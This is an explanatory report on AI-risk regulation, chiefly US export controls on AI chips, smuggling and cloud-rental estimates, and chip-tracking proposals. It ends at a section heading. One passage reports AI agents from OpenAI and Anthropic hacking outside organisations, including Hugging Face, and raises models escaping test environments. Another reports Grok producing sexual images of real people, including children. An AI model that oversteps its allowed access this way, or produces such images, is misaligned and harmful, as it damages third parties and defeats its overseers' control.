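# Regulatory tools for AI risk: limits on access, monitoring of electricity and water, and fines

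## The three tools, and how each could reduce harm

Governments, and sometimes AI companies themselves, use several kinds of rules to reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Limits on access restrict who can get computing power or use a finished AI system. Resource monitoring means measuring the electricity and water that AI data centres use, or requiring operators to report it. Penalties, mainly fines, apply after someone breaks a rule and make doing so costly.

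An export licence is a typical limit on access. Nvidia and AMD, two American designers of AI chips, need the US government's permission to sell their advanced chips to China. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million such chips there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office, had approved more than 879,000. The approvals listed in the records include 75,000 Nvidia chips for the internet company Alibaba and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

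In 2024 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a regulation that requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to file figures every year, including how many cubic metres of water the site took in and how much of that was drinking water. Filing these figures saves water only if somebody acts on them, such as a water authority that refuses to supply a second site in a dry region.

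Fines can scale with the size of the company, as they do under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. *Article 101* lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover.

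### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power developers use to train and run AI systems. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model performs well on a large body of data. Running a model means giving it questions or tasks. Both consist mostly of arithmetic, which is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Each FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it can perform per second.

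*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) mentions a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips that Amazon's cloud business had announced. Each chip can perform roughly 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at the precision common in training. If the developer gets 40% of that in practice, the cluster performs 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a little under five months. A 2023 US order, since revoked, required developers to report above that size. Eight of these chips with their supporting hardware draw 10.2 kilowatts, so the whole cluster needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking.

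Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one H100. The A100, Nvidia's previous generation, performs about a third as many operations per second as the H100, so 30,000 A100s are roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. The conversion leaves out a chip's memory and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, which also affect its quality. The H200, one of the chips that the Chinese licences cover, calculates at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent even though it is better for running large models.

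### Why compute attracts regulators

Tim Hwang drew attention to compute's role in AI governance in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues were later the first to set out the idea in full. Their argument holds only if compute matters a great deal to the most capable systems and a regulator can control it more easily than the data, algorithms and skilled people that developers also need.

On the importance of compute they had good evidence. The amount that went into training notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010 and had grown 350-million-fold in 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys had doubled only every two years or so, which means that much of the growth came from developers spending more and building larger clusters. They had a reason to spend. Researchers had found "scaling laws", regular curves along which a model's error on its training objective falls as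 compute, data and model size increase. (How well the model will do on any particular task is harder to predict.)

The case for control rests on four properties of compute. The first is that it is detectable. A data centre for large-scale AI can cover the area of several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits and a large power connection. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it. Learning that requires the owner to monitor and report what customers do, which raises privacy problems.

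Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, as a last resort by unplugging the network. Data and algorithms lack this property because anyone who has a copy can make another. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. Trained models are just as easy to copy, and once a developer publishes a model's parameters, as developers of open-weight models do, nobody can recall the copies.

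Quantifiability is perhaps the most useful of the four properties to someone drafting a rule. An inspector can count chips and look up their specifications, but nobody has a good measure of how talented a company's researchers are. Finally, very few firms make the chips. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures the large majority of the most advanced ones. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, add that a small number of firms, often just one, dominate several other steps of the supply chain, including chip design and the making of factory equipment. A government can therefore supervise a handful of suppliers instead of thousands of buyers.

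The same writers acknowledge that this approach weakens as algorithms and hardware improve, because a capability that requires a giant cluster today may later need far less compute and money. They argue, however, that the best models will still come from a few large developers for as long as extra compute keeps improving results. That helps if the danger comes from the most capable models, but much less if it comes from a fixed level of ability that everyone eventually reaches. Small specialised models are also hard to regulate this way. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human can, took fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute of models like GPT-4. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Heim and colleagues conclude that compute rules suit risks from a small number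 of compute-intensive models.

### The harms at issue

Many of the harms that worry regulators do not come from such models. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for example by breaking into a hospital's computers. This may or may not require heavy compute.

Nobody intends the harm caused by accidents and loss of control. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) belonging to the developer OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and its rival Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the cases raised the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape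 from a testing environment.

Harm to individuals includes unfair decisions, such as wrongly rejecting someone's benefit claim, and fake sexual images. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get the chatbot Grok to undress real people, including children, in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Those users were also misusing the system, so harm to individuals and misuse overlap as categories.

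Data centres harm the environment in ordinary operation, even without a malicious user or a malfunction. The power plants that supply them produce emissions, and their cooling uses water.

| Harm | Limits on access | Monitoring of electricity and water | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Can keep capable systems from some hostile users; weak against small or already published models | Indirect at best, if power data expose a large training run | Can push companies to build safeguards; weak against an anonymous attacker abroad |
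| Accidents and loss of control | Can delay or stop a risky training run or release | Indirect at best, for the same reason | Can make companies more careful; too late once a catastrophe has happened |
| Harm to individuals | Chip limits do very little; limits on a model's users or functions can act directly | None | Can act directly, if the law sets a clear duty and the regulator can reach the company |
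| Environmental harm | Direct if the limit stops a data centre; an export control may only move it elsewhere | Direct, if somebody acts on the figures | Direct, if the law caps consumption or requires reports |

A chip limit applies before anyone has done anything wrong and restricts harmless and dangerous projects alike, whereas a fine applies only after a breach. Heim and colleagues think that penalties after the event are likely to suit many problems with AI, especially inappropriate use. They would reserve advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate for, such as catastrophes and threats to national security.

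### From rule to harm

The table shows only what each tool could do. A rule reduces harm in practice only if companies comply with it, compliance changes how they behave, and the new behaviour is less harmful. A company can comply without changing its behaviour, for example by filing a form and carrying on as before. The things a rule alters along the way, such as the number of chips delivered or reports filed, are intermediate outcomes. Most of the available figures cover these because they are much easier to count than harm.

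Losses at each step of this chain multiply. Suppose 80% of companies comply with a rule, half of those change their conduct, and the change prevents half of the harm they would have done. If all the companies were equally harmful before the rule, total harm falls by only 20% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5), even though a regulator could truthfully report 80% compliance. If the companies that ignore the rule are also the most harmful, which seems likely for some kinds of misuse, total harm falls by less.

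The Chinese chip licences illustrate the gaps. The government's tables from May 2026 list the transactions as "Approved, not shipped". In July the head of the licensing office told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China was also restricting imports. In August, James reported that most of each buyer's US-licensed allowance had to stay outside the Chinese mainland (*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in its third quarter before it stopped shipping them (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026).

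In July, far fewer chips had reached China than the 879,000 approved. Beijing's import licences, and not only Washington's restrictions, contributed to the low deliveries. Even an exact count of deliveries would not show whether the buyers would have trained dangerous models with the missing chips, whether they found substitutes, or whether anyone was safer as a result.

X produced annual risk reports, but they did not prevent the harm involving Grok. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to identify and reduce the risks that their services create. X had produced three reports, and none of them assessed Grok. In one, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's service or a system related to it. If that is right, X never fully complied, and the process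 failed at its first step. If X's narrower reading is right, the company complied and the harm happened anyway. A count of the reports filed would show full compliance in both cases. The Commission's investigation may settle which reading is right.

### Self-regulation, mandates and mixtures

Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets and enforces its own rules, while a government mandate is a rule that the state imposes and can enforce. A company can adopt a rule within days and knows its systems better than any official, but it can also drop or neglect the rule. After the scandal, xAI, the company that built Grok, pledged to improve, but such a pledge carries no penalty of its own. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images) of famous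 women months later.

Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, warned technology firms in September that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. It had the legal backing of the Online Safety Act, but regulators also need staff to apply a statute. When the Commission's powers over AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, as Stan reported.

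Many real rules mix the two. Under the AI Act, companies can choose whether to sign a code of practice, but the Commission must take into account any commitments they made in it when setting a fine, so those voluntary commitments carry some legal weight. Under the Digital Services Act, the state requires a risk assessment but the company writes it, which is how X came to decide for itself that Grok was out of scope. The US government decides who may buy chips, but its licences require Chinese buyers to have their own compliance and screening procedures, so the buyers' staff do the daily screening.

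## Export controls on AI chips

An export control bars a company from sending a product to certain countries or buyers without a government licence. For AI chips, the US claims jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology as well as those made in America. Nvidia therefore needs permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to sell an H200 to a Chinese company, even though TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan.

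### From application to delivery

Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H100 and H200 perform roughly 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so they score about 16,000. They run about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score, so a manufacturer cannot lower it by quoting the speed at another precision. Chips that score 4,800 or more need a licence for China, as do some lower-scoring chips with high performance for their area.

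The exporter applies for the licence, and BIS and other agencies judge the application. For most advanced chips they start from a "presumption of denial", meaning they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made an exception in January for chips that score below 21,000 and have memory that delivers less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips do not. If the exporter meets certain conditions, officials now consider applications to send qualifying chips from the US to buyers in China or Macau case by case.

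To qualify for the exception, the exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers. It must also confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons users. The buyer has to explain how it will screen customers who use the chips over the internet, and BIS gets a list of any such customers who are from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment to check that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. The exception covers only exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. They incur a 25% tariff on entry, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

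A company's total sales of each product to China are also capped at half of what it has sold to customers in the United States since the product's launch. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) calculated that this cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, more than twice what Chinese factories were expected to produce in 2026. By November, BIS had approved about 879,000 chips, close to that figure.

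After delivery, compliance with the licence depends mostly on the buyer. The buyer must guard the building, screen its customers and keep military users from logging in. If it rents the chips out, it must not pass models trained on them to anyone the licence does not name. BIS promises to check the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate, but it cannot easily inspect a data centre in China. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes the conditions as difficult to audit and enforce, and CNAS calls them almost entirely unenforceable.

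### How the rules changed

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips as a class on 7 October 2022. That rule covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on BIS's measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and the H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold those to China instead. A year later, BIS dropped the link-speed test in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), so exporting either chip to China required a licence.

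Nvidia then designed the H20, whose score of about 2,370 is just under another threshold in the 2023 rule, 2,400. The H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of the H100's speed but has more memory, which makes it useful for running models. China bought almost $18 billion worth. In April 2025 the US required a licence for the H20 too, and Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge. The US agreed to allow sales again in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

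These episodes show a weakness of any rule based on technical thresholds. A designer who knows the threshold can build the best chip that stays below it, and the regulator needs a year or more to react. The US has also tried the alternative of changing the rules often, which makes planning harder for everyone affected. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have controlled the parameters of some AI models. In May, just before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. According to Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing*, officials then promised a replacement and withdrew one in March 2026.

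The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it formally removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule and adds a licence requirement for five countries through which BIS thinks chips leak to China. It also covers data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. The law firm's list of changes does not include the January exception for the H200, so that route seems to remain open on paper.

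| Shipment of advanced AI chips | Rule in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200 or similar, from the US to a buyer in China or Macau | Licence needed; case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| More powerful chips to China or Macau | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| To a company with headquarters in China but located elsewhere | Licence needed; presumption of denial |
| To Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand | Licence needed, except for qualifying American companies, whose suppliers must file reports |
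| To a data centre anywhere that provides a large amount of compute to Chinese companies | Licence needed |

BIS introduced the license requirement for Chinese companies abroad in November 2023. It restated the requirement in May 2026 in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which suggests that some exporters had misunderstood it, perhaps deliberately.

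### The argument over selling

In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the January rule defeats itself. McGuire worked on technology policy at the US National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, when the government wrote the original controls. If BIS applies the rule's conditions strictly, it will have to block nearly every sale. High-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need, is scarce worldwide, so an exporter can hardly promise that making more chips for China will delay no American order. The most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which all have documented relationships with China's military and security services, so their promise to keep the military from using the chips gives little assurance. (The US Department of Defense lists Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company".) If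 BIS is lenient, the conditions protect nothing, because it can rarely prove that a certification is false.

McGuire also objects to the volume of sales. A million H200s would increase the AI compute China installs in 2026 by 250% over what it could install with only its own chips. The formula could do more damage if a later government applied it to better hardware. Half of American sales of the GB300, a Blackwell product, would be about 2.5 million units, enough to increase the compute China installs in 2027 by more than 1,000%. McGuire opposes selling China any AI chips.

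Supporters of selling AI chips to China think a ban harms the American industry more than it harms China. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). The technology think tank ITIF (2025) supports keeping advanced chips out of China's military systems but argues that blocking the H20 went too far, because it would push American firms out of the world market and create openings for Chinese competitors. A company that loses a large market has less to spend on research. Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia's chips also have a reason to keep buying them, which a ban removes.

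The events of 2026 fit neither side's account well. BIS was lenient, as McGuire feared, and approved sales to 10 companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. But the large influx of chips did not happen, because Beijing withheld permission for large imports. AsiaOne reported that several big Chinese internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 sat in storage in Hong Kong. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so under those rules the stored chips have already reached China. Nvidia stopped shipping in November without explaining why.

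That is a problem for the case for selling, which assumes that China will accept dependence on American chips. China might have been more willing in 2021, before America cut off the supply. If so, the controls helped to close the market, and reopening it four years later would not restore the old relationship.

### How many chips get through anyway

A buyer who cannot get a licence may be able to buy smuggled chips. Usually, a company outside China orders servers as if for its own use, and middlemen send them on to China. Selling the chips inside China is legal, so traders there advertise fairly openly.

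*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median estimate for the total through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI compute in China, and the top of the range would be more than half.

Smuggled chips must leave the legitimate supply chain, and nearly all then reach buyers through sellers in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the total separately at each of these two points. For the first, it added up the cases in indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. The resulting median estimate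 was about 530,000.

For the Chinese side of the trade, the researchers multiplied the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Reporters had found between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024, and the researchers allowed for 38 to 150. Sales per seller are much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After the researchers adjusted for buyers who bypass these sellers, their median estimate was about 700,000 chips.

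None of these inputs has a known value, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from a plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the totals shows how uncertain the answer is.

Most of the uncertainty in the supply-side estimate comes from the detection rate, the share of smuggling that investigators or journalists have discovered. Suppose that 140,000 of the H100-equivalents allegedly smuggled to China did arrive. The total would be 175,000 if that were 80% of all smuggling, 560,000 if it were 25%, and 1.4 million if it were 10%. These totals cover nearly the same range as the published estimate for this half of the model, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI chose the middle rate of 25% by analogy with tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%,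 rather than from data on chip smuggling. These comparisons are reasonable, but a different rate could change the estimate by hundreds of thousands of chips.

The agreement between the two halves is also weaker support than it seems, because they rely partly on the same newspaper investigations and probably count some of the same chips. Averaging them narrows the final interval, which is justified only to the extent that their errors are independent. Earlier estimates do not independently confirm the result either. CNAS had estimated about 103,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk had estimated 452,000 in total through 2025, but ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's method for counting sellers.

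Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. In the first, US prosecutors have charged employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, in April and May 2025, though other passages imply that at least half of the $2.5 billion did. Nobody has proved this in court. In the second, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may have reached China, but the model includes the possibility that none did. The evidence is sometimes stronger in smaller cases. In one, a plea deal accepts that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

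Customs records provide evidence of smuggling that does not depend on journalists or informants. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the smuggling cases, the missing $3.2 billion would buy very roughly 130,000 to 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trading partners' figures often differ for legitimate reasons, such as goods changing hands in transit, and some of these servers may belong to the Supermicro case. Still, bookkeeping is an unlikely explanation for a sixfold difference in a product that so many people want to smuggle.

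The consultancy SemiAnalysis has a higher figure. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), its data show that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, so that is more than a million chips. The figure dates from December 2026, so it may include another year of smuggling.

Tighter rules also encourage smuggling. The *Financial Times* found that traders brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips during the three months of the H20 restriction in 2025, and that the far more powerful B200 was the most popular. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling for 2025 is three times its median for 2024. The controls make the trade more expensive but do not stop it. A smuggled server can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and the buyer gets no official support.

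### The effect on China's supply

China has far less compute than the United States, even with smuggling. Epoch AI found from customs and production data that about 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes for itself.

American export controls are only one reason Chinese companies have fewer AI chips than American companies. American companies would have bought more chips anyway because they have more money. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Beijing's import limits further reduced China's chip supply in 2025 and 2026.

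The best evidence that the controls matter is how much Chinese companies tried to buy when Washington relaxed them. The licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, while Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. Companies that expect rationing tend to order too much, so true demand was probably lower, but even half as much would still look like a severe shortage.

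Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, cannot soon fill the gap left by export controls. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei lags partly because other American controls keep advanced chipmaking machines and memory from Chinese factories. Without those controls, a ban on selling finished chips would mostly have moved Nvidia's customers to Huawei.

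This weakens ITIF's argument, at least for the next few years, because Chinese competitors can hardly take over the world market while they cannot meet demand at home. They could still win the protected home market, which would give them the revenue and experience to compete abroad later.

### The effect on Chinese models

A chip shortage affects AI risk only if it changes what developers can build or how widely they can use it. The US has about seven times as much compute as China, a gap of 2.8 doublings. At the historical pace of one doubling every six months, a developer with a seventh of the compute would, by a rough estimate, reach a given size of training run about 17 months later.

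The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than this calculation suggests. One possible reason is that national compute totals are a poor guide to single training runs, because American compute is spread over several rival developers and most of it is used to serve customers. Chinese developers can also copy published methods, train on the answers of American models, and rent chips abroad, and they may be using their chips better.

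Some critics of the controls think the chip shortage taught Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. They often cite DeepSeek, which released a strong model called V3 in December 2024 after training it on about 2,000 H800s. Its engineers could not buy faster chips, so they worked hard to get more out of the ones they had, and then published their methods. These critics argue that the controls have produced more efficient competitors and made the Chinese government determined to build its own chip industry. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more cautiously that controls on hardware alone will not prevent China from developing advanced AI.

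Efficient methods do not cancel an advantage in compute, because an American company can adopt DeepSeek's published techniques and run them on many times as many chips. The H800 was also legal to export when Nvidia designed it, so DeepSeek's success is better evidence of the gap in the 2022 rule than of what a Chinese developer can do under a tight one. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2022. The controls probably made Chinese companies more willing to buy domestic chips, but Huawei's output suggests that willingness has not been the main obstacle.

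The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers by less than the difference in hardware would suggest. Nobody can measure the effect directly, because nobody can observe how these developers would have progressed without the controls. Comparing the best models may also miss part of the effect, because a country with a tenth of the world's compute can train one excellent model and still be unable to run it for as many users or automated agents as its rivals can.

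How much export controls improve safety depends on the danger. A delay of some months gives software companies time to fix the security flaws that a new model can find, before a hostile user has a similar model. In a military rivalry, the relative amount of compute may matter more than when each side reaches a given level. The controls could increase the danger if they made Chinese developers hurry or the US and Chinese governments less willing to cooperate on safety.

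### Checking where chips are

The smuggling estimates are so wide because neither Nvidia nor BIS knows where most exported chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to change that. If it becomes law, the Commerce Department would have a year to require that exported AI chips have some mechanism for detecting whether they have been diverted.

The strictest location check times a signal. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply reaches a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is not evidence that the chip has moved, because the network may be congested,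 and a chip may fail to reply only because its owner has switched it off. The method can therefore confirm that an honest customer still has its chips and give inspectors a short list of the chips it could not confirm.

The industry disagrees about whether chip tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia's representatives told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that they could of course do it, by Foster's account. They never put this in writing. Foster's account is plausible, because a company has reason to leave public objections to its industry group, but it is one supporter's recollection.

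Under the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, the Commerce Department would choose between signals and periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move things around before they arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is a good one, and nuclear inspectors use surprise visits for the same reason. A smuggler could also fool auditors with borrowed or dummy servers, whereas a signed reply is much harder to fake.

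The Chip Security Act's chances improved in December. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Days later, the House text of the defence bill included the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Congress had not passed the defence bill when that report was published on 8 December.

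Location checks would mainly raise the detection rate. In a case like Megaspeed's, 50,000 chips failing to respond would attract attention within days instead of after a long investigation. The chips already in China would stay there, and most would keep working.

More ambitious mechanisms would limit what a chip can do after someone has stolen or resold it. One idea is to let a chip exchange data quickly with only a fixed group of other chips, so that it could still handle small jobs but would be nearly useless in a giant training cluster. Another is a licence that expires, so that the chip slows down or stops unless the issuer sends a new signed code. A chip could also keep a tamper-proof record of its work, which would let an inspector tell whether it had been used in a very large training run.

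Controls that can disable a chip, such as expiring licences, are harder to build than a location check, which may need little more than new software on chips that can already store a secret key. They would probably require changes to the chip's design, which take years to reach customers. They also have to resist tampering by an owner with lab equipment and plenty of time. With an expiring licence, anyone who stole the issuer's signing key or blocked its codes could shut down computers at hospitals and banks as well as those of smugglers. Foreign buyers may not want to depend on a chip that Washington can switch off, and Huawei could use that concern to sell its own chips.

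## Limits on rented computing, training runs and new data centres

A Chinese company can use an American chip without importing it by renting time in a data centre in Malaysia or Japan and sending its work there over the internet. The chip stays where the exporter said it would, so a location check finds nothing wrong.

Until November 2026 American law generally allowed this. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. It is now reportedly renting 100,000 AI chips from the American company Oracle for about $7 billion over five years (Downing, 2026, *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion*). That comes to about $1.60 per chip per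 hour, which Downing puts 43% below the usual rate for an H100, though neither company has said which chips these are. Still, Tencent seems to have got a bulk discount, whereas buyers of smuggled servers pay well above the manufacturer's price.

### How much Chinese companies rent

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese firms rent between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents from cloud companies headquartered in the US. These companies hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold since 2022, and the estimate is based on how much of that Chinese firms could be using after American AI developers have taken their share. The upper figure is a limit on what is possible. It is hard to believe because Chinese customers would have to be renting more than half of everything these companies own while American customers compete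 for the same chips.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 1.03 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It assigns a plausible size to each reported cluster, the most uncertain being one that ByteDance and Oracle run in Johor, Malaysia, and then multiplies the sum to allow for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier is a guess, much like the detection rate in estimates of smuggling. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, also estimates about 1 million for 2026 and expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The two central estimates agree, but they may well draw on the same reports.

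If the true figure for rented compute is near 1 million, Chinese companies get more compute by renting than by smuggling, for which Epoch AI's median estimate was 660,000. ChinaTalk's figure for all of China's compute, including rented chips, is 2.8 million. A second ChinaTalk article reached the same total by estimating how much work Chinese AI systems do. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because that work required only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and the author got to 2.8 million by assuming that 20% of all the chips are busy at any moment. The total would be 1.9 million at 30% and 5.6 million at 10%.

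ChinaTalk also doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with a distant data centre. But in training, only the traffic between chips in the same building has to be fast. The developer sends the data once and collects the finished model weeks later. One reader of the article made this objection and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The training that Carnegie describes in South-East Asia supports the reader's objection.

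### Know-your-customer checks

The estimates are this wide because cloud companies do not have to disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. A know-your-customer rule would require providers to identify customers before serving them, as banks already do.

Suppose a company with an address in Singapore wants to rent 5,000 chips for six months. The provider would first verify the company's name, address and means of payment. It would then trace who owns the company, because the parent may be in Shenzhen. If the order exceeded a set amount of compute, the provider would report it to the government, or refuse it if the owner was on a prohibited list. Small customers, who are the great majority, would only go through the first step.

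In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed a rule that would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could be used for cyberattacks. ChinaTalk was still urging the government to adopt the rule in 2026. In June of that year, two members of Congress introduced a weaker proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Providers with the most misuse to report seem the least likely to report it voluntarily, because they may lose contracts worth billions.

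Mandatory identity checks also have gaps. A customer can rent through a reseller, or split an order among several providers so that none of them sees the whole. Detecting split orders requires a central register, which would collect a lot of commercially sensitive information in one place. Providers can also see how many chips a customer uses without knowing what they are used for. Identity checks therefore work better for keeping out named companies than for spotting a dangerous project by an unknown one.

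### The Remote Access Security Act and the November rule

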